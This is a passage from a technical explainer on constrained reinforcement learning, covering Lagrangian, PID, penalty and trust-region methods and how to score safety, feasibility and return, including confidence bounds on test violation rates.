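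In Szepesvári's two-state example, where a tie meant that no fixed weight singled out the right policy, continual adjustment can produce the right mixture of moving and staying across rounds without producing it in any single round. Suppose the agent always switches to the best policy for the current λ. It then always moves right when λ is below 1 and always stays when λ is above 1. Moving misses the safety limit by 0.6 and raises λ by 0.6η, while staying leaves a slack of 0.2 and lowers λ by 0.2η. These changes balance only if the agent moves in a quarter of the rounds and stays in the rest, which is the right mixture. But when the budget runs out, the tester gets the policy from a single round, which either always moves or always stays. A neural network changes more gradually and may settle in between, though the plain update doesn't guarantee it.

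### Twenty step sizes against twenty penalty weights

The designer no longer chooses a penalty weight but must still choose the step size η. Ramirez and colleagues argue that this is an easier choice because a poor step size leads to a bad solution without changing the problem being solved, which a poor penalty weight does.

They tested this on a small classification task, with no reinforcement learning involved. A linear classifier had to separate 400 points into two equal classes while keeping its average predicted probability of class 0 at 70% or more. Without the constraint that average was about 50%, so the constraint was binding. They ran the Lagrangian method with 20 step sizes from 0 to 100, then used the same 20 numbers as fixed penalty weights. These are five of the 20:

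| Value | Average probability, value used as step size | Average probability, value used as penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 59.6% | 50.0% |
| 0.00215 | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 54.2% |
| 2.15 | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 99.5% |

Fifteen of the 20 step sizes hit the 70% target, but none of the penalty weights did. The weight that came closest, 2.15, more than met the constraint but classified only 74% of the points correctly, compared with 84% for the Lagrangian runs that hit the target.

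Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer grid may well contain a weight between 1 and 2.15 that works. Their successful runs ended with a multiplier of about 1.83, so a fixed weight close to that would probably have worked too. On this task, the benefit of the multiplier is that nobody had to know that value in advance. The setting also favored the multiplier, because the classifier's average could be computed exactly from all 400 points at every update, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to estimate its cost from a limited number of episodes.

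The five step sizes that failed were the smallest, including 0, because they could not raise the multiplier enough within the training budget. The average starts about 0.2 short of the target, so a step size of 0.0001 adds at most 0.00002 to the multiplier per update. Over the budget's 10,000 updates, that adds up to at most 0.2, far below the 1.83 that the task requires. The range of good step sizes is wide, but its lower end depends on the training budget. With a tenth of the budget, step sizes up to roughly ten times as large would have failed in the same way.

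Training with a multiplier took about 5% longer than training with a fixed penalty on this task, and under 2% longer on a larger task with a neural network.

### Overshoot and PID control

In the lava example, λ peaked at 0.36 when the lava count had nearly returned to the limit. The plain update adds up past excesses, so λ keeps rising as long as any excess remains. By the time the agent is back at the limit, λ reflects old violations and is too high, so the agent overcorrects. Then λ falls, often too far, and the violations return.

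Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. A controller that responds only to the accumulated error is an integral controller, and badly tuned integral controllers are known to oscillate. Engineers usually add two terms, one proportional to the current error and one based on its rate of change (the derivative). The resulting PID rule for the multiplier is

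λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ is the current excess J_C − d, I is the running total of excesses (never allowed below 0), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or 0 if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three K values. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule reduces to the plain Lagrangian update.

With K_I = K_P = 0.02 and K_D = 0, the rule gives multipliers of 0.40, 0.48, 0.38 and 0.24 for the lava counts in the table. The first is twice the plain multiplier, and λ starts to fall in round 3, when the plain multiplier is still rising. A real agent would react to the different multipliers, so its lava counts would change. If K_D is positive, the derivative term can also raise λ when the cost is under the limit but rising quickly.

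Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on simulated robots in Safety Gym, and confirmed that unconstrained agents exceeded the cost limits. With the plain update, costs overshot or oscillated in most environments, and adding the proportional term prevented most of this. Increasing the plain update's step size also stopped the oscillation in costs, but it was a poor substitute because the multiplier then swung between extremes and returns fell.

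Ramirez and colleagues found a similar result when minimising cos x with a limit on sin x, a hill-shaped problem that no fixed penalty weight can solve. The plain Lagrangian method also failed, either oscillating around the answer or getting stuck at one end. Adding a strong enough proportional term led it to the right answer for every limit they tried.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adjusts the penalty with a controller that also estimates and cancels outside disturbances, and shows that the plain and PID updates are special cases of this method. All its tests were in simulation.

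### Penalising only the excess

A classical penalty function penalises only the part of the expected cost above the threshold d. It replaces the usual penalty wJ_C(π) with κ·max(0, J_C(π) − d), where κ is a fixed factor. The two penalties can favour different policies.

The agent in the earlier example may average at most 5 lava steps and can choose between a direct route and a full detour. Here, w and κ are both 1.

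| Policy | Return | Average lava steps | Return minus all lava steps | Return minus excess over 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Coin flip | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Always full detour | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The per-step penalty applies even to lava steps that the limit allows, so it favours the full detour. The penalty on the excess favours the coin flip, the best feasible policy here, for every κ above 0.8. That value is the problem's Lagrange multiplier and the weight at which the per-step penalty produced only a tie.

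The learning algorithm has to calculate this penalty from a batch of episodes because the average can't be determined from a single step. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) added the penalty to PPO in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and called the result P3O. P3O is ordinary PPO while the estimated cost is under the threshold. Once the cost exceeds the threshold, P3O applies the full factor κ immediately, without waiting for a multiplier to grow.

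Zhang, Shen and colleagues prove that a finite κ is enough, provided it is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. Penalties with this property are called exact. The lava example shows that κ should be strictly larger, because at exactly 0.8, always going direct ties with the coin flip. The designer rarely knows the multiplier, so P3O can multiply κ by a constant at each step of an update until it reaches a cap. The cap is needed because P3O predicts a new policy's cost from the old policy's data, and the worst-case error grows in proportion to κ. In practice, they found that rescaling the reward and cost signals let one fixed κ work well across their tasks.

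A squared penalty, (κ/2)·max(0, J_C − d)², is smoother but not exact. It is almost flat just above the limit, so it barely penalizes small violations. In the lava example, the best policy under this penalty averages 5 + 0.8/κ lava steps, which is 5.8 for κ = 1 and 5.08 for κ = 10. Increasing κ reduces the violation but does not eliminate it.

The augmented Lagrangian method combines a squared penalty with a multiplier. Above the limit d, each extra unit of cost lowers the objective by λ + κ(J_C − d). The second term responds immediately to a violation and is zero at the limit, where λ alone provides the penalty needed to hold the cost there. Ramirez and colleagues note that this method is equivalent to adding a proportional term to the multiplier update. This equivalence explains why the proportional term worked on their hill-shaped problem, because a large enough squared penalty turns the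 hilltop into a valley around the right answer.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) refines the same idea by measuring how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters. It weakens the squared penalty where the cost changes steeply, to avoid overshooting, and strengthens it where the cost hardly changes.

All these penalties act only after a violation. In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a barrier that penalises the agent as its cost approaches the limit. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) instead extend P3O with a small incentive for the agent to stay below the limit. These methods may prevent violations, but they can also lower the agent's return by keeping it from incurring cost that the limit allows.

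### Limiting each change of policy

Predicting whether the next policy will be feasible is difficult because the agent has not run it yet. *Constrained Policy Optimization*, or CPO (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), relies on predictions being reasonably accurate for policies close to the current one. At each update, CPO maximizes the predicted gain in return while keeping the predicted cost within d and the new policy within a distance δ of the old one. The distance is the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policies within this distance form the trust region.

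If CPO could solve each of these small problems exactly, the cost of the new policy would be at most

d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action in any one state can change the expected future cost, as estimated under the old policy. This bounds the violation at every update, which the Lagrangian method doesn't do, but the bound is loose. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is about 1,400ε, so even ε = 0.1 would allow a cost 140 above the threshold. With γ = 0.9, the extra term is only about 13ε.

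CPO also cannot solve the small problems exactly. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) lists three sources of error: the limited sample of episodes, the simplified formulas that CPO uses for return and cost, and an approximate calculation with a very large matrix. As a result, some updates break the constraint, and CPO needs extra steps to recover.

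Their own method, FOCOPS, removes the last two sources. It first works out the best nearby policy as if the policy could assign any probabilities at all, without the restrictions of a neural network. That policy has the form

π*(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp[(A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a))/β],

where A and A_C are the advantages of action a, meaning how much it raises the expected return and the expected cost compared with the old policy's usual behaviour. The number β controls how far the policy moves, and ν is a price on cost. FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate π* as closely as possible.

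For example, if an action has A = 0.5 and A_C = 0.4, and β = 1, the exponential factor is about 1.11 when ν = 1, which favours the action, and about 0.74 when ν = 2, which counts against it. In the practical version, Zhang, Vuong and Ross adjust ν with the same rule as a Lagrange multiplier, raising it while the cost is above the threshold and lowering it otherwise. FOCOPS can therefore have the same delay, even though it limits how far each update moves the policy.

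### Alternating between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses no multiplier. At each iteration, the algorithm estimates the current policy's cost. If the cost is within the threshold plus a small tolerance, it takes one step to increase the return, ignoring the cost. Otherwise, it takes one step to reduce the cost, ignoring the return. If the policy violates several constraints, the algorithm picks any one of them and reduces its cost. It switches between return and cost immediately, whereas a Lagrangian agent may stay too cautious for many iterations while its multiplier falls.

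Xu and colleagues prove that, after T iterations of CRPO, both the shortfall in return and the constraint violation are at most proportional to 1/√T. The best earlier violation bound they cite for a Lagrangian method, when the policy generalises across states, is proportional to 1/T^¼. Halving the violation bound therefore takes four times as many iterations with CRPO and sixteen times as many with the Lagrangian method. The proof covers policies stored in a table and one form of function approximation, both with a particular learning rule.

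CRPO's guarantee also holds only for a final policy drawn at random from all those that passed the cost check during training. A tester who takes the last policy instead may get one that exceeds the cost limit because its latest update was meant to increase return.

### Putting the budget in the state

Sauté changes what the agent can observe. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add to the state a number z that records how much of the cost budget remains. It starts at d, and after each step

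z ← (z − c)/γ,

where c is the cost of that step. The division by γ reflects that later costs count for less, so the remaining budget goes further. Without discounting, z is a simple countdown. An agent with a budget of 5 lava steps would see 5, then 4 after its first lava step, and so on. If z falls below 0, the agent loses its task reward for the rest of the episode and instead receives a large penalty n at every step.

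The agent can therefore learn to take a risky shortcut when it has budget to spare and avoid the shortcut when little budget is left. Any standard learning algorithm can train the agent, since the problem is again an ordinary Markov decision process. If the designer varies the starting budget during training, a single policy can learn to respect a range of limits.

Sauté doesn't adjust its penalty during training. It uses a fixed reward on an enlarged state, and in that sense it is a form of reward shaping. But its budget applies to every episode instead of the average, so the coin-flip agent, which meets an average limit of 5 lava steps, breaks Sauté's limit half the time. Sauté matches the strict limit exactly only as the penalty n grows to infinity, and training has to use a finite n.

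### What these methods do not provide

Proofs that the Lagrangian method works rest on strong assumptions. Tessler and colleagues prove that their version converges to a feasible policy if every local minimum of the cost is feasible, so that an agent reducing its cost in small steps never gets stuck above the limit. They also require the multiplier to change ever more slowly relative to the policy. Neural networks don't guarantee the first condition, and the proof assumes that training continues indefinitely, so it doesn't guarantee a feasible policy when a fixed budget runs out.

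The methods also need tuning. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that Lagrangian methods were sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate, and Hazra and colleagues reported the same problem in 2025. Tuning also depends on the scale of the rewards. Stooke and colleagues explain that multiplying all task rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the right multiplier ten times as large, so the settings that control it must grow too. They largely solved this by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's, after which learning was nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues tuned every method before comparing them, and no method was best on all tasks. A fair comparison with a fixed penalty should count the training runs used for tuning.

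Ramirez and colleagues note that if the multiplier λ never stops rising, the constraint may be impossible to satisfy. With a fixed penalty, an impossible constraint looks the same as a penalty weight that is still too low.

Most of these methods also don't keep the agent safe while it learns. CPO comes closest, but its guarantee allows some violation and depends on finding a feasible update each time. The Lagrangian method usually starts with λ = 0, so the agent first learns its task as if lava were harmless. The multiplier can't rise until the agent exceeds the lava limit.

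## How should feasibility and return be scored together?

Whichever method trained the agent, the tester has a record of the policy's task reward and a record of its cost. Shaped return, which training has already computed, combines the two into a single number, but it is a poor score because it depends on the penalty weight and leaves out the threshold.

Suppose three trained policies have the following averages per episode, and the limit on cost is 25.

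| Policy | Return | Cost | Shaped return, w = 1 | Shaped return, w = 2 | Shaped return, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 40 | **60** | 20 | −100 |
| Careful | 80 | 24 | 56 | **32** | −40 |
| Timid | 30 | 2 | 28 | 26 | **20** |

The winner by shaped return depends on the weight, and Careful wins only for weights between 1.25 and about 2.27. Under the limit, Careful is the right choice because Fast is inadmissible and Careful earns more than Timid. If the limit were 50, the right choice would be Fast, and if it were 10, it would be Timid, but the shaped returns in the table would be the same in both cases.

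Shaped returns from runs with different weights aren't comparable either. If a Lagrange multiplier falls from 2 to 1 during training, Careful's shaped return rises from 32 to 56 with no change in its behaviour.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced Safety Gym, gives a further reason to keep the two quantities separate. Safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. At a weight of 5, Timid gains 110 points over Careful because its cost is 2 rather than 24, although both are within the limit.

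### Return, cost and a feasibility flag

Ray and colleagues report average return and average cost separately. They rank every agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that meets it, regardless of return. They compare feasible agents on return and on the cost accumulated during training.

Roy and colleagues reported the return, a yes-or-no flag for feasibility, and the return over feasible policies only for each setting of their penalty weights. They tested each final policy on 1,000 episodes.

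Averaging return over only the feasible policies takes the feasibility threshold into account, but it can overrate an unreliable method. Suppose one method produces one feasible policy in ten runs, with a return of 90, while another produces ten feasible policies with an average return of 70. The first method scores higher despite failing in nine of its ten runs, so the number of feasible runs must be reported with the average.

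The tester should also apply the flag to each run before averaging. If five runs have a cost of 5 and five have a cost of 44, their mean is 24.5, which is within a limit of 25 even though half the policies break it. A trimmed average can hide even more violations. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) highlights the feasible method with the highest interquartile mean return, an average that leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results. This trimming makes sense for return, but if applied to cost, it could discard the runs that violated the limit.

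A feasibility flag also changes abruptly at the limit. On one navigation task in CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues measured a return of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1 for FOCOPS, against 34.3 and 24.9 for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. With the cost limit at 25, FOCOPS counts as unsafe and the Lagrangian method wins the task. The 0.2 difference in cost could easily be noise, so a report should give the cost and its confidence interval alongside the flag.

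Tomilin and colleagues summarise results across tasks with two measures, the percentage of tasks on which a method was safe and the number it won, meaning those on which it had the highest return of any safe method. A method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. The Lagrangian method was safe on 96% of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty level but won only two, while P3O was safe on 71% and won eight.

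### Comparing policies without a threshold

If the designer has not settled on a threshold, a Pareto comparison discards only the policies that are clearly inferior. A policy is Pareto-efficient if no other policy improves on its return or its cost without doing worse on the other. Fast, Careful and Timid are all Pareto-efficient, so the comparison does not choose between them. If the tester counts only the cost above 25, the violations become 15, 0 and 0, and Timid is no longer Pareto-efficient because Careful has a higher return with the same violation.

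*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used Pareto frontiers to compare methods across a range of fixed penalty weights. A designer who later sets a limit can read the best available return off such a frontier.

Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, go on to pick a winner. Their benchmark consists of nine planning and scheduling problems from operations research, such as deciding when to switch power stations on. They first find the Pareto-efficient methods and then score each one by

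S_α = αR̃ − (1 − α)C̃,

where R̃ and C̃ are the return and the violation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each environment. The number α, between 0 and 1, says how much return matters relative to safety. They compute the score for 101 evenly spaced values of α, and the method that wins for the most values is the best performer.

This is again a shaped return, with 101 weights instead of one, and it still does not use the threshold. With the raw costs of the three policies above, Timid wins for 45 values of α, Fast for 41 and Careful for 15. Timid therefore wins overall, although Careful is the best policy that meets the limit.

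Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling can shrink large differences in violation and so favour methods with high returns. For example, adding a fourth policy with a return of 90 and a cost of 1,000 stretches the cost scale so far that the costs of 40, 24 and 2 become 0.038, 0.022 and 0. The new policy is worse than Fast on both return and cost and never wins, but adding it makes Fast, which is infeasible, the winner for 95 of the 101 values.

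A Pareto comparison can't replace a feasibility check. In the reported results, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier was Pareto-efficient in seven environments but met the cost limit of 25 in only five.

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) groups results on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, by return and compares the share of unsafe episodes within each group. This prevents a method from looking safer merely because it earns less return. The comparison doesn't show how often each method reaches the high-return groups, so the overall distribution of returns is still needed.

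### Counting steps and counting episodes

As the earlier example showed, very different agents can have the same average rate, such as 1% of steps in lava. Suppose a test consists of 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, and the agent spends 1,000 of those 100,000 steps in lava. Here are three ways that could happen.

| Episodes with any lava | Lava steps in each | Share of steps in lava | Share of episodes with any lava |
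|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 200 | 5 | 1% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1% | 100% |

When all episodes have the same length, the step rate equals the episode rate multiplied by the average share of lava steps in the episodes that contain any. In the middle row, 20% × 5% = 1%. Any two of these numbers determine the third, so reporting two is enough to show how often the agent fails and how much of a failed episode it spends in lava on average.

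Which one matters more depends on the kind of harm. If a single touch of lava destroys the robot, the agent in the bottom row loses a robot every episode, and the agent in the top row loses one every hundred episodes. If damage builds up slowly with time in the heat, the total is about the same in all three rows.

When episodes differ in length, the violation rate also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose 500 episodes last 20 steps with one lava step each, and another 500 last 180 steps with none. Dividing all lava steps by all steps gives 0.5%. Computing a rate for each episode and then averaging gives 2.5%. With a limit of 1%, the agent passes under the first calculation and fails under the second, so the tester has to choose the calculation in advance.

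The word "violation" also needs a precise definition. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* counts an episode as violating when its total cost exceeds the threshold, and defines violation magnitude as the average excess across those episodes. The paper applies both measures during training, but they work equally well for a final policy. Suppose Careful's average cost of 24 comes from a cost of 10 in half its episodes and 38 in the other half. It meets a limit of 25 on average, but exceeds that limit in 50% of episodes, by an average of 13. If a single unit of cost counts as a violation, all of its episodes are violations.

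### How bad the worst moment is

A count of unsafe episodes doesn't distinguish slight violations from severe ones. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two robots under a contact limit of 200 newtons. One presses with 201 newtons and the other hits something with 500, but each has one unsafe episode.

Their remedy, the Violation Severity Index, uses two numbers for each limit: the threshold, and a higher "severe" level. The depth of a violation is

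depth = min(1, excess over the threshold ÷ (severe level − threshold)).

With a severe level of 400 newtons, a force of 201 newtons has a depth of 0.005, 300 newtons has 0.5, and anything at or above 400 has 1. Each episode receives the depth of its worst violation of any limit, or 0 if it was safe. The index is the average depth over all episodes, which equals the share of unsafe episodes multiplied by their average depth. The policy with the best safety record in the tabletop tests was unsafe in 18% of episodes and had an index of 0.104, so its unsafe episodes had an average depth of about 0.58, more than halfway from the limit to the severe level.

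The index uses only the worst moment, so a brief knock and a long press of equal force receive the same depth. Fan and colleagues also caution that equal depths don't mean equal harm across different limits. They mostly set the severe level at twice the threshold, so a depth of 1 can mean a force of 400 newtons or a held object tilted by 30 degrees.

An average can also hide a rare but severe violation, because one episode in a hundred at depth 1 gives the same index as all hundred at depth 0.01. When a limit must hold at all times, the tester should also report the largest violation in the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build a similar maximum into training in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*. They express the limit as a function c that must never rise above 0, and their algorithm estimates the highest value c will reach from each state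 onwards.

### Success and safety in the same episode

For tasks with a clear goal, the most useful number is often the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal without violating a constraint. Separate success and safety rates aren't enough to calculate it. If an agent succeeds in 90% of episodes and stays safe in 80%, it does both in 70% to 80% of them, depending on how often its failures and violations occur in the same episodes.

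*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts the episodes that reach the goal and, separately, those that do so without violating a constraint. It does this throughout training because counts of safe arrivals stay comparable when the layout of the environment changes, whereas returns change with the length of the safe path. The same reason applies to final tests.

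SafeVLA-Bench applies this idea to robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. Fan and colleagues left the tasks in two existing benchmarks unchanged and scored the recorded movements against limits on quantities such as contact force, tilt and the displacement of nearby objects. They report the success rate, the safety rate and the share of all episodes that succeeded but were unsafe. Subtracting that share from the success rate gives the rate of safe success.

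A test of success alone would have missed the unsafe behavior in both the tabletop and kitchen tasks. Fifteen of the policies tested on tabletop tasks succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet 18% to 28% of these policies' episodes were unsafe. On kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful episodes broke at least one limit.

The successful-but-unsafe share can mislead when reported alone, because an agent can lower it by failing. OpenVLA-7B had the lowest share on the tabletop tasks, at 10.8%. But it broke a safety limit in 22.6% of its episodes, so it also failed the task in more than half of those. Its severity index was the third worst of the 18 policies.

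### The control run

None of these scores shows that the penalty caused the good behaviour. To show that, the tester also needs the unpenalised control described earlier, and that control must break the limit. Ray and colleagues included unconstrained agents in their experiments to show that the environments were not "trivially" safe. Quint and colleagues tried five fixed penalties on Atari games, including a penalty of zero.

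CRAX contains two clear cases where the cost limit of 25 was not binding. At the easiest level, PPO trained on the task reward alone met the limit, with a cost of 20.2 on a task where a humanoid must stay below a certain height and 15.0 on a task where a two-legged walker must avoid stepping on hazards.

On the humanoid task, a fixed penalty weight of 1 reduced the cost from 20.2 to 15.0 and the return from 5,230 to 3,874. The unpenalised agent already satisfied the constraint, so the penalty lowered the return by about a quarter without enforcing anything. Reporting only the penalised agent, which also satisfied the constraint, would hide this. Under the benchmark's own rule, the unpenalised agent ranks first on this task because it has the highest return among the safe methods.

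Whether a limit is binding also depends on the algorithm. Tomilin and colleagues trained soft actor-critic without a penalty on the same humanoid task for the same 500 million steps, and the agent exceeded the limit that PPO had met. A control that uses a different algorithm can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

If the control turns out to be feasible, the designer can tighten the limit or choose a harder version of the task, but this changes the question being tested. It is better to base the limit on the control's behavior from the start. For the speed-limit tasks in CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues measured how fast an unconstrained agent moves, then set the limits at 100%, 75% and 50% of that speed.

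The control also provides a natural scale. Ray and colleagues divide an agent's excess cost by the excess of unconstrained PPO:

normalised violation = max(0, J_C − d) / max(ε, J_C,control − d), with ε = 10⁻⁶.

A value of 1 means the agent is no better than the control, and 0 means it meets the limit. If Fast is the control, its excess is 15, so a penalised agent with a cost of 30 scores 5/15, or about 0.33, which means the penalty removed two thirds of the excess. When the control is feasible, the denominator is ε, and an agent 1 unit over the limit scores a million. A value this large is a sign that the limit was not binding.

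### The idle policy

Even when the limit is binding, a feasible agent may have stopped doing its task. At the hardest level of a CRAX task in which a six-legged robot must walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground, five methods had costs between 1.1 and 1.6, far below the limit of 25. Their returns were 0.0 or 0.1, compared with 15.6 for unpenalised PPO. All five count as safe, and P3O ranks first on the task with a return of 0.1.

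Quint and colleagues published a similar result from Safety Gym. On one driving task, their agent committed 1.1% as many violations as an unconstrained agent but earned only 0.5% of its return.

An agent can idle and still get a return above zero, because some tasks, such as the walker task in CRAX, reward it simply for staying upright. FOCOPS scored 877 on that task at the easiest level, while P3O scored 9,137. The tester should measure the return of a policy that just stands still and compare scores like 877 against it.

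The remedy is to set a minimum level of task performance before the test. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares methods by the highest reward among those with a safety probability of at least 50%, and by the highest safety probability among those with a positive reward. Without the reward requirement, a motionless agent could win the second comparison.

Ramanujam and colleagues use a stricter standard. Most of their problems contain no randomness, so an optimisation solver can compute the highest return achievable without violating a constraint. They call an environment solved to "reasonable optimality" if an agent's return is within 35% of that optimum and its violation is below 25. The optimum is a fairer benchmark than the unconstrained control's return, which may be out of reach for any agent that obeys the constraints. It also helps distinguish an agent that earns little because it is idle from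 one whose task leaves little room for reward. No such optimum is available for the six-legged robot, so a return near zero could mean that the methods failed or that walking within the limit is close to impossible.

Roy and colleagues made a minimum success rate one of the constraints, requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The agent that had met all five limits but never reached the goal then learned to do both. Under this constraint, an idle policy is automatically marked infeasible.

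### Matching the metric to the limit

The control run and the minimum level of performance apply to every kind of limit, but the number used to reach a verdict depends on how the designer phrased the requirement. Test episodes can reveal a violation of the strictest kind of limit, but they can't show that it always holds. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) requires safety at every step from every starting state of interest, and proves it using a known model of how the system moves.

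| What the designer requires | Number that decides | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode of at most d | Mean cost, compared with d separately for each run | Number of feasible runs and their average return |
| At most a given share of steps in violation | Violating steps divided by all steps | Share of episodes with any violation |
| Cost of at most d in nearly every episode | Share of episodes with a cost above d | Average excess in those episodes |
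| No violation at any step | Number of episodes with any violation, which must be zero | Largest violation, and results for each type of starting state |
| A physical limit where the size of a breach matters | Worst violation in each episode | Share of unsafe episodes, and time spent over the limit |
| Reaching a goal safely | Share of episodes that are both successful and safe | Success rate and safety rate separately |
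| No threshold yet | Pareto frontier of return and cost | Results for the unpenalised control |
| No threshold, but a known rate of exchange between return and cost | Shaped return, with that rate as the weight | Return and cost separately |

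## How many test episodes and training runs does a verdict need?

All of these metrics are estimates from a limited number of test episodes and training runs. More test episodes measure one trained policy's behavior more precisely, while more training runs, each with its own seed, show how often the reward produces such a policy. Neither can make up for too few of the other.

### One policy or the whole recipe

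Suppose a designer trains five agents with the same penalty and tests each one for 1,000 episodes. Four of them never touch lava, and the fifth touches it in half of its episodes. The violation rate across all 5,000 episodes is 10%, but each agent's own rate is either 0% or 50%.

If the designer only needs one agent to deploy, any of the four clean ones will do, and its 1,000 episodes provide a lot of evidence about it. But if the designer wants to know whether the penalty works, for instance because the agent will be retrained every month, the sample size is five training runs, not 5,000 episodes. Treating all the episodes as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9.2% to 10.9% for the violation rate, but one failed run out of five is compatible with a true failure rate for training runs of anywhere from 0.5% to 72%.

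With S runs and E test episodes per run, the variance of the overall average is

σ²_between/S + σ²_within/(S × E),

where σ²_between measures how much the policies differ from one another and σ²_within how much the episodes of a single policy differ. In the example, the first term alone gives a standard error of 10 percentage points and the second only 0.3. Testing each agent for 10,000 episodes would shrink the second term and leave the first as it was. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares agents with and without memory, reaches the same conclusion about final success rates: the differences between seeds are real, so only more seeds reduce the uncertainty they cause.

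Differences between training runs can be extreme. Yun and colleagues trained ten CPO agents to fly a simulated quadrotor below a ceiling and tested each for 1,000 episodes. Overall, 70% of the episodes were safe, but the worst agent exceeded the ceiling in all 1,000 of its episodes.

### When the test finds no violations

A clean test doesn't show that the violation rate is zero. If a policy violates the constraint in a share p of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

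p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true violation rate were higher than the formula's value, a test with no violations would happen less than 5% of the time, so this value is a 95% upper confidence bound on the rate. When the number of test episodes, n, is large, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Test episodes | Upper bound after no violations | Upper bound after one violation | Chance that a policy with a 2% violation rate looks clean |
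|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 13% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | about 2 in a billion |

A designer needs 299 test episodes without a violation to support the claim that at most 1% of episodes contain one. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 such episodes.

Many published tests are smaller than this. Wang and colleagues count an episode as violating if it breaks the constraint at any step, and compute the rate over 100 test episodes, so even zero violations would be consistent with a true rate of 3%. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark of power-grid control, uses five seeds and between 10 and 50 test episodes per seed. For a single policy, 10 episodes without a violation rule out only violation rates above 26%, and 50 rule out only rates above 5.8%.

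Running more test episodes usually takes little compute. On the CRAX tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, testing a policy for 1,000 episodes would take a million steps, or 0.2% of the 500 million used to train it.

### When it finds some

The same reasoning works when the test does find violations. For k violations in n episodes, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σᵢ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, with i running from 0 to k.

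The left side is the probability of seeing k violations or fewer. A lower bound comes from the probability of seeing k or more. These are called exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson bounds. Standard statistical software computes them, but often as a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After 100 episodes without a violation, the upper end of that interval is 3.6%, compared with 3.0% for the one-sided bound.

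With a limit of 1% of episodes and a test of 1,000, there are three possible outcomes:

- With 4 violations or fewer, the upper bound is below 1% and the policy passes.
- With 16 or more, the lower bound is above 1% and the policy fails.
- With 5 to 15, the test hasn't settled the matter.

The middle range is wide enough that a policy with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes this test only about 44% of the time. A policy with a true rate of 0.2% passes about 95% of the time. A designer who wants a clear verdict should therefore aim for a policy well inside the limit or plan a longer test.

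### Why steps don't count as separate trials

Steps in the same episode depend on one another, since an agent standing in lava now will probably still be there at the next step. For this reason, n in the formula should not be 10,000 for a test of 100 episodes with 100 steps each. Using that value would wrongly imply that a clean test shows the agent spends less than 0.03% of its steps in lava.

For example, the earlier agent that spends one episode in 100 entirely in lava has a 37% chance of never touching lava in a 100-episode test. After such a test, the correct upper bound on the share of episodes with any lava is 3%, the bound for 100 trials. If all episodes have the same length, the share of steps in lava can't be higher than the share of episodes with any, so the same bound applies to it.

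Binomial bounds only apply to yes-or-no outcomes. When the limit applies to a rate of steps or an average cost, the tester can compute one number per episode and base the confidence interval on those numbers.

Episodes aren't always independent either. *Memory or a Clock?* tests its agents on 64 new maps with four random seeds per map, for a total of 256 episodes, but an agent that fails on a map may well fail there all four times. According to the paper, the number of maps limits the evidence for claims about maps in general. The same goes for lava layouts, starting positions or weather conditions that a test reuses.

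### Choosing the winner and then testing it

The bounds assume that the tester chose the policy before seeing its test results. Searching for a good penalty weight breaks this assumption.

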